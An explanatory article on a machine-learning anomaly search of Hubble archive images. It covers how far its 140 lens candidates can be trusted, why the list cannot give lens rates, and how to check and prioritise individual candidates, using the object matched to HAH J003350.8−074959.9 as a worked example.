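Protege did best on the stars and worst on the galaxies, so good results on one kind of data don't reliably predict good results on another. How much labels from earlier searches helped or hurt also depended on the program and the mix of labelled objects.

Sreejith and Nichol left out AnomalyMatch because it learns its features directly from images. If it had done better or worse, they could not have told whether its features or its use of the labels was responsible. So the more relevant comparison is still Gómez and colleagues' test on Galaxy Zoo images, in which AnomalyMatch and Astronomaly performed similarly.

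A second search can recover objects that the first one missed. Sreejith and Nichol combined PineForest and Protege to search 10,000 Euclid images and kept 29 lenses and candidates. Networks, volunteers and experts had already searched the same Euclid data release, but nine of the 29 were missing from the published lens catalogues that Sreejith and Nichol checked for it.

The same should be possible with Hubble. AnomalyMatch has already scored every cutout, so inspecting the next 5,000 would need no new computation. Astronomers could also look for the closest matches to the best lens candidates, as Grespan and colleagues did.

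### Why the list cannot give rates

To estimate how many objects of one class are in the archive, an astronomer would correct the number on the list for mistakes and missed objects:

N = np / c

The number of lenses in the archive depends on what share of the 140 listed candidates are real and what share of all real lenses the search found. If 70 percent of the candidates are real, the archive contains 196 lenses if the search found half of them, or 1,960 if it found 5 percent. The list is consistent with both totals because neither share is known.

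Even a reliable total would not give the rate for the whole sky, because astronomers choose where to point Hubble. Garvin and colleagues identified 417 lenses and candidates, 40 percent of which had been deliberate targets. Removing the targets would not remove the bias, because 63 percent of the 198 new candidates lie within 3 arcminutes of a known or possible galaxy cluster. Some of these are chance alignments, but Hubble observes many clusters, and their extra mass makes lensing more likely.

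O'Ryan and Gómez could estimate completeness by adding simulated lenses to real cutouts and scoring them, or by looking up the scores of known lenses and mergers. The published table does not include anomaly scores, so other astronomers cannot use it for the second method.

### How other astronomers have used the list

Cheng and colleagues used the list to test AI models. Grespan and colleagues cite the Hubble search as evidence that learning from a user's labels works on very large surveys.

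Neither use confirms what the individual objects are. The most useful outside assessment so far is probably the community feedback that reduced the number of new lens candidates to 86.

### Checking an object from the table

The catalogue is available from Zenodo, a public data repository, and from the CDS, the Strasbourg data centre that runs SIMBAD. The Zenodo release, by O'Ryan and Gómez, also includes the cutouts, sorted by class. Version 1.6 is the better one to use because the original release contains the older list of lenses.

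The first row printed in the paper is a good example of how to check an object:

| Source number | Right ascension | Declination | Class | Referenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4000862191779 | 8.461384° | −7.833325° | Lens | False |

The first step is to remove any nominal objects. The Zenodo release has no nominal class, so this may be necessary only for the CDS copy. The example is a lens candidate, so this step does not remove it.

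The next step is to repeat the literature search. The 2023 search by O'Ryan and colleagues is a better starting point than the later one because it covered SIMBAD, NED and VizieR within 5 arcseconds of each object, while the later one relied mainly on SIMBAD and a 3-arcsecond radius. Comparing positions directly with the volunteers' lenses and the 2023 mergers would also be useful.

This comparison matches the example to HAH J003350.8−074959.9, a lens candidate listed by Garvin and colleagues that lies 1.1 arcseconds away. The two are almost certainly the same object, so at least one of the 86 "new" lens candidates had already appeared in a paper three years earlier. The match lies well within the 3-arcsecond radius, which suggests that SIMBAD had not linked the position to that paper.

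The rows printed in the paper include only one other unreferenced lens, and it has no match in the volunteers' main list. Two lenses are too few to estimate how many of the 86 are already known.

The match also makes the example a stronger candidate. Three members of Garvin's team agreed that it was a highly probable lens.

A useful next step after the literature search is to look for images taken through other filters. Among the interacting galaxies from 2023, 45 percent also had measurements through F606W, a bluer Hubble filter, and 11 percent through the still bluer F475W. If the new list is similar, nearly half its objects already have the data for a basic colour comparison.

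Checking that existing measurements are consistent with each other is also important. For the example, Garvin and colleagues give an arc radius of 0.88 arcseconds, a magnitude of 22.1 for the central galaxy and a redshift of 0.16. At that redshift, the arc would require about 65 billion solar masses inside it, but the galaxy would be only about 500 million times as bright as the Sun. That is more than 100 solar masses per solar luminosity, far too much for the centre of an ordinary galaxy. Either the redshift is wrong or the object is not a lens of this kind, so the central galaxy's redshift is the first thing to measure.

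### Choosing which candidates to observe

Before requesting telescope time, astronomers should check whether a useful spectrum already exists. Garvin and colleagues found one for HAH J083420.3+452506.9, a lens candidate whose arc is so close to the central galaxy that a single optical fibre probably collected light from both. The central galaxy has a redshift of 0.65, but the spectrum contains emission lines that suggest a second galaxy at about 1.67. The lines are faint, so the second redshift needs confirmation.

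Several experts should then look at the remaining candidates. When Grespan and colleagues regraded 358 lens candidates that earlier searches had considered good, only 107 kept one of the top two grades.

The best targets for spectra are candidates that are likely to be real and bright enough to measure quickly. Observing a candidate that has an 80 percent chance of being real and needs one hour yields 0.8 expected confirmations per hour, compared with 0.1 for one that has a 40 percent chance and needs four hours. The second may still be worth observing if it would be much more valuable, such as a very distant jellyfish galaxy or a lens with two background sources.
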